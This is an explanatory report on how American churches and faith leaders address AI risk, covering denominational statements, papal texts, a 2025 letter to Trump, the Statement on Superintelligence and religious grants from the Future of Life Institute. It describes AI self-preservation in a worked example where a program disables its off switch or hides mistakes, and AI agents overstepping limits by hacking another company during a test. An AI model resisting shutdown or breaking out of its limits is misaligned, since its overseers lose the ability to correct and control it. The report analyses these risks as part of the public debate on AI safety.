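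Two other cases concern a seminary student who relies on AI summaries of his assigned books and teenagers who have never written a school paper without ChatGPT. The advice again depends on what the work does for the person doing it. The researchers suggest that the student slow down his studies or fold some of his coursework into his church internship, and that the youth pastor start by asking the teenagers how and why they use ChatGPT.

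In the guide's framework, the researchers write that God is sovereign over "even the most advanced AI systems" and that no technological development catches him off guard. They offer this as comfort and do not add a warning. A reader could take it as a reason not to worry, but it does not have to be one, since Southern Baptists also believe that God is sovereign over war and abortion and work hard to prevent both.

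In April 2026 Lifeway, the convention's publishing house, invited pastors, professors and representatives of every Southern Baptist agency to its headquarters in Brentwood, Tennessee, to draft a statement with broader support. Lifeway published the *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) in June. Its principal drafter was Jason Thacker, an ethicist who had also led the work on the 2019 principles. Lifeway thanked the presidents of all six Southern Baptist seminaries and of the ERLC for their support, but delegates never voted on the statement.

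The drafters, writing for ministers, advise pastors to tell fellow leaders and the congregation how they use AI, and to reconsider any use they cannot be open about. They also advise pastors to check what AI systems produce, avoid uploading members' private information, and never let AI replace counselling or personal mentoring. Missionaries, they write, should not present AI as a substitute for themselves.

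Lifeway's own polling found that 61% of Protestant churchgoers were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity, while 28% were not. That concern helps explain why the Brentwood drafters wrote about what AI will do to the church. They asked nothing of governments and set no limits on what AI companies may build. They said believers who work in the industry should treat the job as a way of loving God and neighbour, but did not say which projects they should refuse.

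### The 2026 conventions

The Brentwood Statement came out in the same month as the Orlando convention, but none of the 11 resolutions the committee proposed there was about AI. The closest, on the physically gathered church in a digital age, was more about livestreams than AI. It would have delegates affirm that watching a service online does not fulfil the biblical pattern of meeting in person, and that churches should not perform baptism or the Lord's Supper virtually.

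Baptist Courier's *America 250, Immigration, Assisted Suicide, Disabilities Addressed in SBC Resolutions* (2026) reports that delegates adopted the digital-age text, along with others on subjects such as immigration, antisemitism and political violence. The 2026 convention therefore appears to have adopted nothing on AI. The Brentwood drafters' list of earlier Southern Baptist work on AI included only the 2019 principles and the 2023 resolution.

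The delegates who met in Orlando did not update their 2023 position on AI, but this is weak evidence that they were indifferent to the subject. The committee has room for about ten subjects a year and had dealt with AI three years earlier. In 2023 delegates declined to take up a floor proposal condemning paedophilia, and nobody would conclude that they were indifferent to that. However, delegates adopted the 2023 position before AI agents could break into a company's computers.

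State conventions can act independently of the national one. Alabama Baptists adopted four resolutions at their meeting in Trussville on November 17–18, 2026, including one about concerns over AI, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). Yaffee's *No machine bears the image of God* (2026) reports that the state's mission board then reminded believers that AI is a tool that does not supersede faith in God or the Bible. The article's headline, which had the Baptists laying down "the law on AI", overstates a state convention's authority.

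Sermons can differ a good deal from these texts. Joseph Hutchinson, 74, preaches to about 150 people at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina. In a sermon on the Book of Revelation in the autumn of 2026, he warned that "AI wants to be God" and linked AI surveillance to the end times. He told Tim Higgins, a Wall Street Journal columnist whose piece also ran in Mint as *AI has a god problem*, that he was hearing more anxiety about AI than about anything else in some 50 years of preaching.

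Hutchinson was far more alarmed than the Brentwood drafters, but his politics were closer to Trump's than to those of people who want to restrain AI. He hoped AI would find cures for illnesses and agreed with the president that America should not slow down and let China get ahead. If the end times are coming anyway, a law on AI will not stop them, and the urgent thing is to be ready. Hutchinson is one preacher in one small church, so his example does not show how common such sermons are.

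### The 2025 letter to Trump

Two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, made the most direct appeal to President Trump in an open letter in May 2025. Eighteen pastors and faith leaders signed it, according to *Trump praised by faith leaders for AI leadership* (Parks, 2025). Moore, who is not related to the ERLC's Russell Moore, runs a public relations firm, leads the Congress of Christian Leaders and served on Trump's evangelical board during the 2016 campaign. Rodriguez is president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference and spoke at Trump's first inauguration.

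They began by expressing their support for Trump, calling him the "AI President" and "the world's leader now by Divine Providence to also guide AI". They described themselves as "pro-science" and in favour of economic prosperity and American economic leadership, and pointed out that technology helped their own ministries around the world. They wrote that they wanted to see the AI revolution "accelerating responsibly" rather than slowing down.

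In the letter's central sentence, the signatories said they wanted the country to move quickly on powerful AI tools for medicine and other practical uses, but did not want it to build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Perrigo notes in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, passed the letter to journalists, and sees the letter as a sign of growing ties between religious and AI safety groups.

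The division depends more on what a system is like, and whether anyone can control it, than on how people use it. A program that predicts protein shapes counts as a tool even if it beats every biologist at that task, because it pursues no goals of its own. A system that plans and acts alone, outperforms people generally and cannot be reliably stopped falls on the other side. Many real systems lie in between. If a company gave an AI agent the goal of curing a disease and let it run experiments unsupervised for weeks, the agent would be both a useful tool and fairly autonomous.

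The final words of the sentence can also be read two ways. The signatories may have opposed all smarter-than-human machines for now, because nobody knows how to control any of them. Or they may have opposed only the uncontrollable ones, which would let a company build a smarter-than-human machine as soon as it claimed it could control it, and companies usually claim that.

They cited warnings by Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman that AI would take away jobs in most industries and might eventually cause human suffering. They wrote that creating an intelligence beyond human capabilities raised "profound theological and ethical questions". They also claimed that nearly all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary or where people live without guardrails. Evangelicals had also rejected pure leisure as a goal in their 2019 principles.

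The signatories were careful not to suggest that the United States should do anything but win the AI race with China. They said, "There is no alternative. We must win," and asked only that it not be "a victory at any cost".

The letter is weakest on this point. Perrigo notes that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task better than a human expert. If that is the goal, winning the race means building something very close to the machine the signatories had just said nobody should build. They did not define victory differently, for example as having the best medical tools or the strongest AI industry. Advisers who wanted to go faster and advisers who wanted limits could therefore quote different paragraphs of the letter to support their positions.

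Their request to Trump was modest. They wanted him to set up an advisory council, or assign an existing agency or council, to convene leaders to consider not just what AI "CAN do but also what it SHOULD do". They did not ask for a law, a pause, mandatory testing or a ban on the machines they had warned about, so Trump could have granted the request without stopping any project.

A modest request may have been good tactics. The two ministers had access to a president who prized speed, and they might have lost that access by asking for a moratorium. A council could also have recommended stronger measures later. But the letter should count as a warning about uncontrollable AI and a request for advice, which is well short of a call for strict regulation.

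### Rome and Athens

Five months later, in October 2025, Johnnie Moore signed a firmer text, a joint statement on AI ethics that Christian and Jewish leaders signed at a summit in Rome hosted by the American Security Foundation. The Christian signatories included Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and Kristine Torjesen of BioLogos, a Christian group that works on faith and science. The Jewish signatories included Micah Goodman of the Shalom Hartman Institute, a Jewish research centre, and Rabbi David Bashevkin of the media project 18Forty.

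Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* lists the principles the leaders agreed on: accuracy, transparency, privacy and security, human dignity, and the common good. The leaders wanted independent evaluation of AI systems and safeguards for children and other vulnerable people. They worried that people would defer to systems that sound authoritative, and that biased systems would discriminate against people who are already vulnerable. They also said that people must refuse to worship AI, whatever it achieves.

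They then noted that AI companies were racing to move beyond tools and build superintelligence. The signatories drew what they called a collective moral red line, that nobody should develop superintelligence "until we agree it is safe, controllable, and desired by the broader public".

Unlike Moore and Rodriguez's letter, this red line would forbid something until certain conditions were met. Two of them, safety and control, are mainly for engineers to establish. The third depends on what the public wants, so a company that solved every technical problem would still need public support to go ahead. The signatories did not say who "we" were or how to measure what the public wanted, so each company might decide for itself that the conditions had been met. Even so, legislators could build on the red line with a law that names a regulator and a test.

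The two texts also differ in their political language. The May letter, written for Trump, is full of talk of winning, prosperity and acceleration. In Rome, the signatories appealed to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, adopted Pope Francis's requirement that progress respect the ecosystem, and warned about discrimination. A conservative Protestant might find the language of the Rome text less familiar, even though Johnnie Moore signed both. Speaking for herself and not the group, Torjesen went further in an article calling for an international ban on using AI to wage war autonomously.

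The National Association of Evangelicals has called the document the Rome Call for AI Ethics, but the Rome Call is an earlier Vatican-backed pledge that the Christian and Jewish leaders cited and built on. The Rome Call has no red line on superintelligence.

A second summit took place in Athens in 2026, around the time Leo XIV published his encyclical. The National Association of Evangelicals reports that participants reaffirmed the joint statement and launched Moral Compass, an initiative intended to bring religious and technical people together, teach religious leaders about AI's effects, and develop tools that assess whether AI systems align with ethical and religious values. In AI safety research, "alignment" usually means that a system pursues the aims its developers intended. The participants seem to have meant something closer to giving answers that respect a believer's values. A system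 could give such answers and still resist being switched off.

The association's account of the Athens meeting lists the joint statement's principles but omits its red line, the signatories' opposition to building superintelligence under present conditions. It describes the shared goal as a "pro-human AI future", with better education and cures for disease. In *A Christian Vision for the Future of AI*, a Wall Street Journal opinion piece that July, Kim (2026) likewise called the principles "the moral architecture of the AI age" and wrote that people "must shape AI before it shapes us".

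### The National Association of Evangelicals on public policy

The association's other work on AI has been more concrete. When it issued a policy statement on AI in October 2026, it had been taking positions on particular laws for more than a year. Higgins cited the statement in his column, along with the encyclical and a Presbyterian summit, as evidence that churches were taking up the subject.

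In a 2025 overview for its members, the National Association of Evangelicals said that wise state and federal policy was one of the most important ways to honour human dignity as AI developed, so it opposed a federal ban on state AI laws. It welcomed the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025. The act requires online platforms to remove sexually explicit images, including AI-generated ones, when the person shown did not consent to their publication and reports them. The association was also following a bill to strengthen online protections for minors under 17.

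The National Association of Evangelicals joined other faith groups in a message to Congress about chatbots before a House hearing. The groups wanted lawmakers to ensure that algorithms did not reinforce "self-harm, addictive or exploitative patterns" and instead steered people towards human connection and hope. In February 2026 the association sent a letter titled "Supporting Survivors of AI Exploitation".

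All of these are about harms that have already happened to identifiable people, often children. Members of Congress can vote on them now, and evangelical groups have decades of experience campaigning on pornography and child protection. Superintelligence offers lobbyists none of these advantages. The association has still given it some attention, and interviewed Max Tegmark on its podcast. Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the best-known campaigners against building superintelligence.

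AI is still a small part of what the National Association of Evangelicals talks about. The statements listed on its website include four on immigration or refugees from 2024 and 2025, and only one on AI, the Rome document. The list also includes a 2016 statement called "Reduce the Threat of Nuclear Catastrophe", so the association has been willing to speak about a technology that could kill enormous numbers of people without waiting for such a disaster to happen.

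### Other faith bodies

Latter-day Saints (Mormons) make up only about 2% of American adults but are among the most Republican religious groups. Their leaders also have more authority over local congregations than Southern Baptist leaders do. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has put guidance on AI in its handbook, which local leaders follow. Elder Gerrit Gong, one of its apostles, has taught, as a rule for members' religious life, that AI "cannot replace revelation or generate truth from God".

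Gong has also spoken to the industry. At a Vatican City summit in October 2025, he repeated his call for a faith and ethics evaluation of AI models, which would examine, among other things, how they portray religious traditions. This would be useful to a church whose beliefs outsiders often get wrong. The evaluation would not show whether people could control the models.

Jewish institutions took up AI early. In June 2019 the law committee of the Conservative movement, a Jewish denomination and not a political group, approved an opinion by Rabbi Daniel Nevins on AI and autonomous machines. He considered who is responsible for the harm these machines cause and whether they can carry out religious duties. In 2023 Jewish and Muslim representatives signed the Vatican-backed Rome Call. The Jewish signatories, unlike Nevins, were addressing governments and companies. Both communities are small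 in the United States and lean Democratic, so their statements are unlikely to sway many Republicans directly, though they widen the coalition.

Mainline Protestants, who belong to older and generally more liberal denominations than evangelicals, took up AI in earnest only in 2026. The Presbyterian Church (U.S.A.) held an AI summit in August. On October 1 the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, a mainline church despite its name, released a theological paper meant to widen discussion of AI (Potter, 2026, *ELCA releases paper on artificial intelligence considerations*).

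The National Council of Churches, whose 37 denominations have about 30 million members, met in Philadelphia later that month. Its board approved four statements, on religious freedom, the death penalty, Cuba and voting rights. The meeting also included a breakfast roundtable on AI, according to Episcopal News Service's *National Council of Churches adopts 4 statements on range of pressing issues* (2026). The council plans a longer gathering early in 2027 to decide how its members might work together on guidance and guardrails for AI.

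## Do religious leaders warn of superintelligence and loss of control, or of other harms?

Religious leaders who warn about AI mostly warn about unemployment, lonely children, autonomous weapons and the power of a few companies. Several of their statements mention superintelligence and loss of control, but usually in only a few sentences. A handful of short texts from 2025 give these risks more prominence, and evangelicals helped write or signed all of them. So a pastor who bases a sermon closely on one of the longer documents will probably not warn his congregation about losing control of AI.

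### The Catholic texts

Six of the 117 paragraphs in *Antiqua et Nova* (about 5%) touch on superintelligence, loss of control or the destruction of humanity, several of them for only a sentence or two. Education and human relationships each take up eight paragraphs.

The two Vatican departments behind the note first mention artificial general intelligence and superintelligence while defining AI, and report a fear that these technologies "could one day eclipse the human person". In a footnote, they then criticise transhumanists, who want technology to free people from their biological limits, for treating the body as an obstacle. The departments are objecting there to a philosophy popular among enthusiasts for superintelligence, and do not discuss what such a system might do.

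They return to artificial general intelligence near the end, in a section on God. There they worry that people who have drifted from religion will look to AI for meaning and end up worshipping something they made themselves.

The passage closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers is a single paragraph on the goals people give to AI systems. The departments write that these systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", even when nobody can reconstruct how the systems reached those goals. They concede that as models learn more independently, people's ability to keep control of them "may effectively diminish". The paragraph states the problem clearly but starts from a different assumption than the researchers do. If AI systems always pursued the goals people assigned, the main task would be to choose good goals and keep bad people from controlling the systems. Researchers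 worry that training can produce goals that nobody assigned.

The Vatican's 2025 note *Antiqua et Nova* discusses extinction in its section on war. It argues that it is a small step from machines that kill precisely on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction, and reports that some AI researchers therefore see an "existential risk" to whole regions or to humanity itself. It says this danger "demands serious attention", but in the next paragraph it calls such risks "theoretical" and describes misuse by people with malicious intentions as the more pressing concern.

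That ranking was easier to defend in January 2025 than after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked another company during a test. The departments also leave out much of the researchers' argument by tying extinction to weapons. A system without weapons could do great damage through computer networks, or by persuading or paying people to act for it.

In his G7 speech, Pope Francis warned of a different kind of loss of control, in which a judge can still overrule a program but no longer feels able to. This could worsen the loss of control that researchers fear, because officials used to deferring to a system are less likely to notice when it stops following their instructions.

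The Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) led its publication-day report on Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* with the pope's warning about "new forms of dehumanisation". In a passage quoted in a column in Mint, Leo calls dehumanisation "an ancient and ever-new temptation" that now takes a technical form, and describes it as building a future that excludes God and treats other people as a means.

Pope Leo's best-known demands, on work, weapons and the power of companies, concern what people do with AI. People have always been able to harm one another, but losing control of a machine would be new, because no earlier machine could have outwitted its makers. A Catholic could still apply Leo's broad call to "disarm" AI to systems that escape human control.

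### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the AI safety group that had given journalists the evangelical letter to Trump, released a much more direct text, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

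*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists three religious figures among the notable signatories. Two are the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, who had signed a joint Christian and Jewish statement on AI in Rome that same month. The third is Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI. The best-known conservative signatories were Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck.

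They signed alongside Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. A conservative judging the statement by its signatories could therefore find reasons to trust or distrust it. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* named both kinds of signatory in its headline, and disclosed that the Future of Life Institute donates to its publisher. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, also reported the statement to its followers when the statement had about 29,000 signatures.

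Most of the others signed within days. The Future of Life Institute reported almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October. By July 2026 the total was 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō.

A signature does not show which danger the signatory had in mind, because the organisers' preface lists several: economic obsolescence, disempowerment, the loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, threats to national security and "even potential human extinction". Moore and Kim, however, explained their concerns, and both mentioned control. Moore repeated the line from the letter to Trump about smarter-than-human machines "that nobody knows how to control", and added that building them would be unnecessary as well as "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Kim warned against rushing to build "machines and mechanisms we cannot control".

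Kim's objection to a race "without clear and morally informed parameters" is milder than the text he signed, because it suggests that a race with such parameters might be acceptable. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also signed, played down the prohibition too, calling it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Some supporters therefore read the statement as a demand to stop, and others as a demand for proof of safety. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, did not sign, but he said that nobody should invent superintelligence until they can prove it is safe, according to Euronews (2025).

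The institute also released a poll of Americans in which 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, restated the 5% figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't show that, since a person can want regulation and still want America to develop superintelligence first.

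### What each statement stresses

The table compares the main religious statements by their framings, meaning the harms and values they put forward. The Statement on Superintelligence, written by a secular group, comes last for comparison. A dash means that a framing is not one of a statement's main themes, though the words may still occur in it.

| Statement | Human dignity | Idolatry and Babel | Work | Children and AI companions | War | Concentrated power | Loss of control |
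|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evangelical principles, 2019 | Main theme | – | Against lives of pure leisure | – | Human review of lethal action | Public should help shape the rules | No governing authority for machines |
| Southern Baptist resolution, 2023 | Main theme | God alone creates life | – | – | – | – | – |
| *Antiqua et Nova*, January 2025 | Main theme | AI as a substitute for God | Deskilling, replacement | Children treating people like chatbots | Ban on autonomous weapons | A few companies | Six brief passages |
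| Letter to Trump, May 2025 | – | – | Job losses | – | – | – | Main theme |
| "A Future for the Family", 2025 | Guarding the human body | – | Work that has dignity | Protecting childhood | – | Society should steer innovation | – |
| Elder Gong's Istanbul address, 2025 | Named in its title | AI cannot be God | – | – | – | A small group setting AI's morals | – |
| Rome joint statement, October 2025 | A shared principle | No worship of AI | – | Safeguards for children | – | – | Red line on superintelligence |
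| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | Main theme | Tower of Babel | Main theme | Weakened relationships | Just war, disarming AI | Main theme | Less prominent |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | In the preface | – | Economic obsolescence | – | National security | Disempowerment, lost liberties | Main theme |

The statements with the most religious authority discuss loss of control the least. An encyclical and a doctrinal note bind Catholics to some degree, and thousands of delegates voted for the Southern Baptist resolution. The three texts that treat uncontrollable machines as a central problem are an open letter, a summit statement and a petition. Moore signed all three, and Kim signed two. Because the signatories overlap, fewer prominent religious leaders may be concerned about superintelligence than one would expect from the number of statements.

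"A Future for the Family", published in the religious magazine First Things, shows why counting words is unreliable. The signatories included Kevin Roberts, president of the Heritage Foundation, and Albert Mohler, president of the Southern Baptist Theological Seminary. They urged Americans "to take back control, as a society, of our pathways of technological innovation". They meant control over the direction of technology, and over the companies that set it, for the sake of the family. Somebody searching religious texts for "control" could easily misread this as a warning about losing control of AI.

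Theology does not prevent religious writers from warning about loss of control, and Jones (2025) makes it one of his main concerns in *God, Humanity and AI*, a commentary for Liberty magazine that a Seventh-day Adventist news site republished. He writes that autonomous systems with superhuman abilities "would be, by nature, uncontrollable", and cites a RAND study that found warning signs in current models, including deception and self-preservation. He also describes people gradually handing over tasks until machines run most things. Several of his references are to the Future of Life Institute or its director, so the technical part of his case comes from the secular AI safety movement. His religious argument is that Silicon Valley's faith in AI is a rival religion, in which humans have no special status worth protecting.

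### The secular case, and a conservative version of it

Secular warnings about AI usually begin with extinction. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists as notable signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Turing Award winners and the writers of standard textbooks. The list is persuasive to readers who trust computer scientists.

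Many people in the field also give a probability of extinction, which they call "p(doom)", and some multiply it by the number of lives at stake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety programme would cut the chance of extinction by one in a thousand. With 8 billion people alive, that is worth 8 million lives on average. If a trillion more people would be born as long as humanity survived, it is worth another billion. Counting future people makes the programme look more than a hundred times as valuable, and a donor who accepts this calculation will find it hard to justify spending on anything else.

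Religious leaders rarely base their warnings about AI on the number of future lives at stake. Christians believe they have duties to their descendants, but usually think of these as obligations to particular families, nations and churches, not as a reason to maximise the number of people who ever live. Catholic moral teaching also holds that some acts are wrong whatever their total benefit, which gives Catholics reason to be wary of settling moral questions by calculation. When the Vatican departments compared the dangers of AI, they cited historical atrocities, not estimates of the future.

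There is also a political reason. The White House memo against effective altruism included concern for future people among its charges, and a pastor who made the calculation above would invite the same accusation.

Dignity is easier to preach than probabilities, but it gives little help in deciding how much a country should give up to avoid catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is one in ten, it should give up a great deal, but if the chance is one in ten million, it should probably give up very little. Someone who knows only that human beings have infinite worth cannot tell these cases apart. The secular case also doesn't need to appeal to the trillion future people, because extinction would kill everyone alive now, including the listener's children.

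Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor who describes himself as a conservative, tried to put the secular case against superintelligence in conservative terms at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington in September 2025. About 1,200 people had registered, including Trump administration staff. He said superintelligence would ruin five things that national conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with extinction and put his own p(doom) at well over 50%. He then said many people he talks to seem "weirdly unconcerned" about extinction because they find it too speculative or distant, so he would spend the rest of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived.

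He drew his examples from his audience's politics. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs and never assimilate. He said permanent unemployment would make every family dependent on welfare, and that AI tutors would teach children the values of the Bay Area. He told religious listeners that AI developers were summoning a "sand-god", since silicon comes from sand. He ended by calling for governments to shut down all development of superintelligence worldwide, a demand as strict as any from the secular side. To the argument that China would then build it first, he replied that the two countries were racing off a cliff and neither could win.

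Miller thought his talk went well, citing good questions from the floor and interest from conservative media, but nobody surveyed the audience before and after. People who choose a session on AI and the American soul may already dislike AI. Other speakers at the conference dealt with unemployment, censorship and transhumanism, so many of those present could have agreed with four of his five arguments without accepting that AI might kill them. Because he made all five at once, it is impossible to tell which one worked.

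### Can a machine that does not think get out of control?

The Catholic texts are difficult to use as warnings about loss of control. The Vatican departments hold that AI can neither think nor feel empathy, and they add in a footnote that even a future artificial general intelligence that seemed truly intelligent would "still remain functional in nature". A churchgoer could reasonably conclude that something with no mind or will of its own will not turn against anyone.

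A system can be hard to stop without wanting anything in the human sense, so the conclusion does not follow. A chess program beats nearly everyone who plays it without wishing to win. It only needs to be able to score positions, work out where each move leads, and make the move.

The same three things could lead a system to avoid being switched off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program earns 10 points for finishing a job, and that there is a 20% chance its operators will stop it first. If it leaves the off switch alone, it will average 8 points. Disabling the switch takes time and loses it 1 point, but then it is sure to finish, so it gets 9. A program that picks the option with the highest score will disable the switch, without any fear of death or resentment of its operators.

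The operators could take away 3 points for touching the switch. Disabling it would then earn only 6, and the program would leave it alone. But they would also have to think of every other way the program could avoid being stopped, such as hiding the mistakes that would make them want to stop it. A more capable system can find more of these ways, which makes it harder to list them all in advance. Real AI systems are more complicated, and researchers disagree about how consistently they pursue any aim, so the example shows only that a program doesn't need consciousness to resist being stopped.

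The Vatican departments accept that AI systems achieve goals, make decisions and sometimes find solutions their programmers did not foresee. A priest could therefore tell his parishioners that a machine has no soul and still warn them that it may be dangerous. He could even say that it is more dangerous because it has no soul, since a soldier may refuse a wicked order out of conscience and a machine has no conscience.

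Christians also know the story of Adam and Eve rebelling against their creator, and the columnist in Mint points out that this makes the idea of AI turning on its makers easy for Bible readers to recognise. But the story doesn't fit well with official Catholic teaching on AI. Adam and Eve sinned because they were free to obey and chose not to, and the Vatican says machines don't have that freedom. A preacher who uses the story will hold his audience's attention, but may leave them thinking that the danger is a machine that chooses evil.

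Denying that AI has experiences may also help people keep control of it. If many people believed that an AI system was conscious, they would see switching it off as killing, and some would object. A Catholic who accepts the Vatican's view would not have that reason to hesitate. The same column mentions a New York Times report that Anthropic lobbied the Vatican, without success, to change its views on whether AI could be conscious. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, distanced his company from this and called it "a real safety issue" when people attach religious force to AI models or surrender human judgment to them.

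### Alarm about the end times

Some preachers fear AI far more than the Vatican does. Joseph Hutchinson, the South Carolina pastor who preached on AI and the Book of Revelation, believes in the rapture, when Christ will take true believers up to heaven. Many evangelicals expect it to come before a period of terrible suffering called the tribulation. Hutchinson told the columnist that what AI is leading to "doesn't scare me", but he is troubled for people who "aren't ready".

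Hutchinson said that the more people hear predictions of doom from AI, the more they conclude that "the preacher must have been right". AI researchers who warn of catastrophe hope that people will act to prevent it, but a preacher who sees the same catastrophe in scripture has no reason to expect that they can. Hutchinson sides with Trump against a slowdown and wants his listeners to be ready instead.

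Other writers draw on the same part of the Bible and reach different conclusions. The Vatican departments cite a verse from Revelation about an image that speaks and demands worship when they warn that AI may be a more seductive idol than the silent ones of the Psalms, but they don't suggest that the end is near. Jones writes that future AI systems could lead people astray in ways that resemble "the figures of apocalyptic prophecy", and calls for licensing, safety standards and legal liability for AI companies. A preacher's support for regulation probably depends less on whether he mentions Revelation than on whether he thinks its events have a fixed date. Two writers and one pastor are too few to show how common each view is.

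Some secular advocates have considered using these beliefs to their advantage, and one proposed a website that would present AI to evangelicals as the Antichrist. A Catholic convert who grew up evangelical replied that such a site would have made them less likely to take AI risk seriously. They wrote that a chatbot claiming to be Jesus is no more convincing than a man who does, and that many evangelicals have "antibodies" against such arguments, having seen them lead to cults. They also thought it dishonest to steer people's religious beliefs without sharing them.

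A second Christian objected that believers who care most about the end times generally expect a battle between God and a personal Satan, and that a runaway AI would seem to them an impersonal force, more like a giant meteor. The advocate agreed to consider dropping the idea. Both critics already take part in discussions of AI risk, so they may be more sceptical than most churchgoers. But others would probably also consider such a site dishonest, and it would be very damaging if journalists found that an AI safety donor had paid for it.

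### Limits on using AI or on building it

A person could accept everything the Vatican teaches about dignity and still want rules only for how people use AI. Laws could bar employers from letting a program fire workers, companies from selling children chatbots that pose as friends, and armies from letting machines choose their targets. These laws would protect human dignity without stopping a company from training a more powerful system.

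*Antiqua et Nova* mostly focuses on particular uses of AI. It asks readers to evaluate "individual applications of AI in particular contexts" and to consider the purpose, the means and the view of the human person behind each one. This works well for a diagnostic tool or a drone, but less well for a general system that could both tutor and hack. OpenAI's agents broke out during testing, before any customer had used them, so a rule about applications would have come too late.

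The Church sometimes objects to making a thing at all. It condemns human cloning for any purpose because it holds that the procedure itself offends against human dignity. The Vatican departments also supply a possible argument of this kind against superintelligence, though they do not make it themselves. Citing Francis, they write that technological progress should not increasingly replace human work, because this would harm humanity. AI companies say they want to build systems that outperform people at essentially every cognitive task. If it is wrong to aim at replacing human work, then that aim is wrong too, even before anyone uses the system.

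Concern for human dignity can support a ban on building superintelligence, but it doesn't require one. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Moore and Kim signed, would let development go ahead once scientists agreed that it was safe and the public wanted it. A Catholic who thought it wrong to make human work worthless would object even then. Other Catholics could reply that a safe system would leave people free to decide which jobs to keep for themselves, and that the duty is to share its benefits fairly.

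In September 2026 two Catholic specialists backed a slowdown. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to pace the development of automated AI, while President Trump told the United Nations that he planned to encourage AI, "not rein it in". In *Experts*, written for the Catholic agency OSV News, Gina Christian (2026) reported that Matthew Harvey Sanders, whose company makes a chatbot trained on Church teaching, called the industry's warnings "reasonable" and "overdue". Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University and a member of a Vatican working group on AI, said people should respect the judgment of those closest to the technology, because they know best what it can do.

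Neither man was speaking for the Church. Green's reason for listening to the warnings was that experts gave them, and a secular AI safety group could give the same reason. A conservative who distrusts AI companies could ask why he should believe people who are building the thing they say they fear.

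## Who funds and organises religious work on AI?

Churches pay for most of their own statements on AI. Southern Baptist congregations fund their convention through a common budget, and the Vatican, the Catholic bishops and the Latter-day Saints rely mainly on members' donations and their own assets. Outside funders pay for conferences, teaching materials, podcasts and press work.

Outside groups were most visibly involved in the three texts that warn most plainly of uncontrollable machines. Perrigo reported that representatives of the Future of Life Institute, a secular AI safety group, sent the 2025 evangelical letter to journalists. The institute also organised the Statement on Superintelligence. The American Security Foundation hosted the Rome summit where Christian and Jewish leaders drew their red line. People can sincerely believe a text that others organised, but a critic looking for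 outside influence would start with these three.

### The Future of Life Institute

Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014. Elon Musk gave it $10 million the next year for research grants, and Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, added a little over $1 million. By far the largest gift came in 2021, when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the institute tokens of another cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million on paper.

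The institute therefore has roots in effective altruism and some effective-altruist money, but most of its known wealth came from a man outside Dustin Moskovitz's circle who has supported some of the movement's causes. Few conservative critics are likely to make that distinction, though a defender could point out that Musk, whom many of them admire, was an early donor.

The best record of the Future of Life Institute's religious spending is a grants programme that closed to applicants in February 2026. The institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects* offered up to $1.5 million in total, in grants of $30,000 to $300,000. The archive lists 16 winning projects, so the average grant was at most about $94,000 if the institute kept to its ceiling. One of the projects supports Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative on AI. The institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026)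 lists a recommended grant of $174,000 for it.

About five of the 16 projects target American religious groups that lean Republican. Besides the Latter-day Saint initiative, the institute is paying for work by The Gospel Coalition, a leading evangelical website, and for a curriculum on the dangers of "social AI" from Wheaton College, an evangelical college in Illinois. Another grant funds small-group sessions in evangelical churches. New Polity, a Catholic media organisation, is to hold an event in Washington themed on the pope's encyclical. The other winners include Hindu, Muslim, Reform Jewish and Eastern Orthodox projects, several of them abroad.

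Applicants had to propose moral red lines that nobody should cross. The institute told them the choice of lines was "obviously up to each group", then offered the evangelical letter to Trump as an example and referred them to its own position on AI. A critic could call this paying for agreement, though the institute could answer that it was looking for people who already agreed. Both descriptions fit, since a funder can shape a debate by choosing among applicants, without telling anyone what to write.

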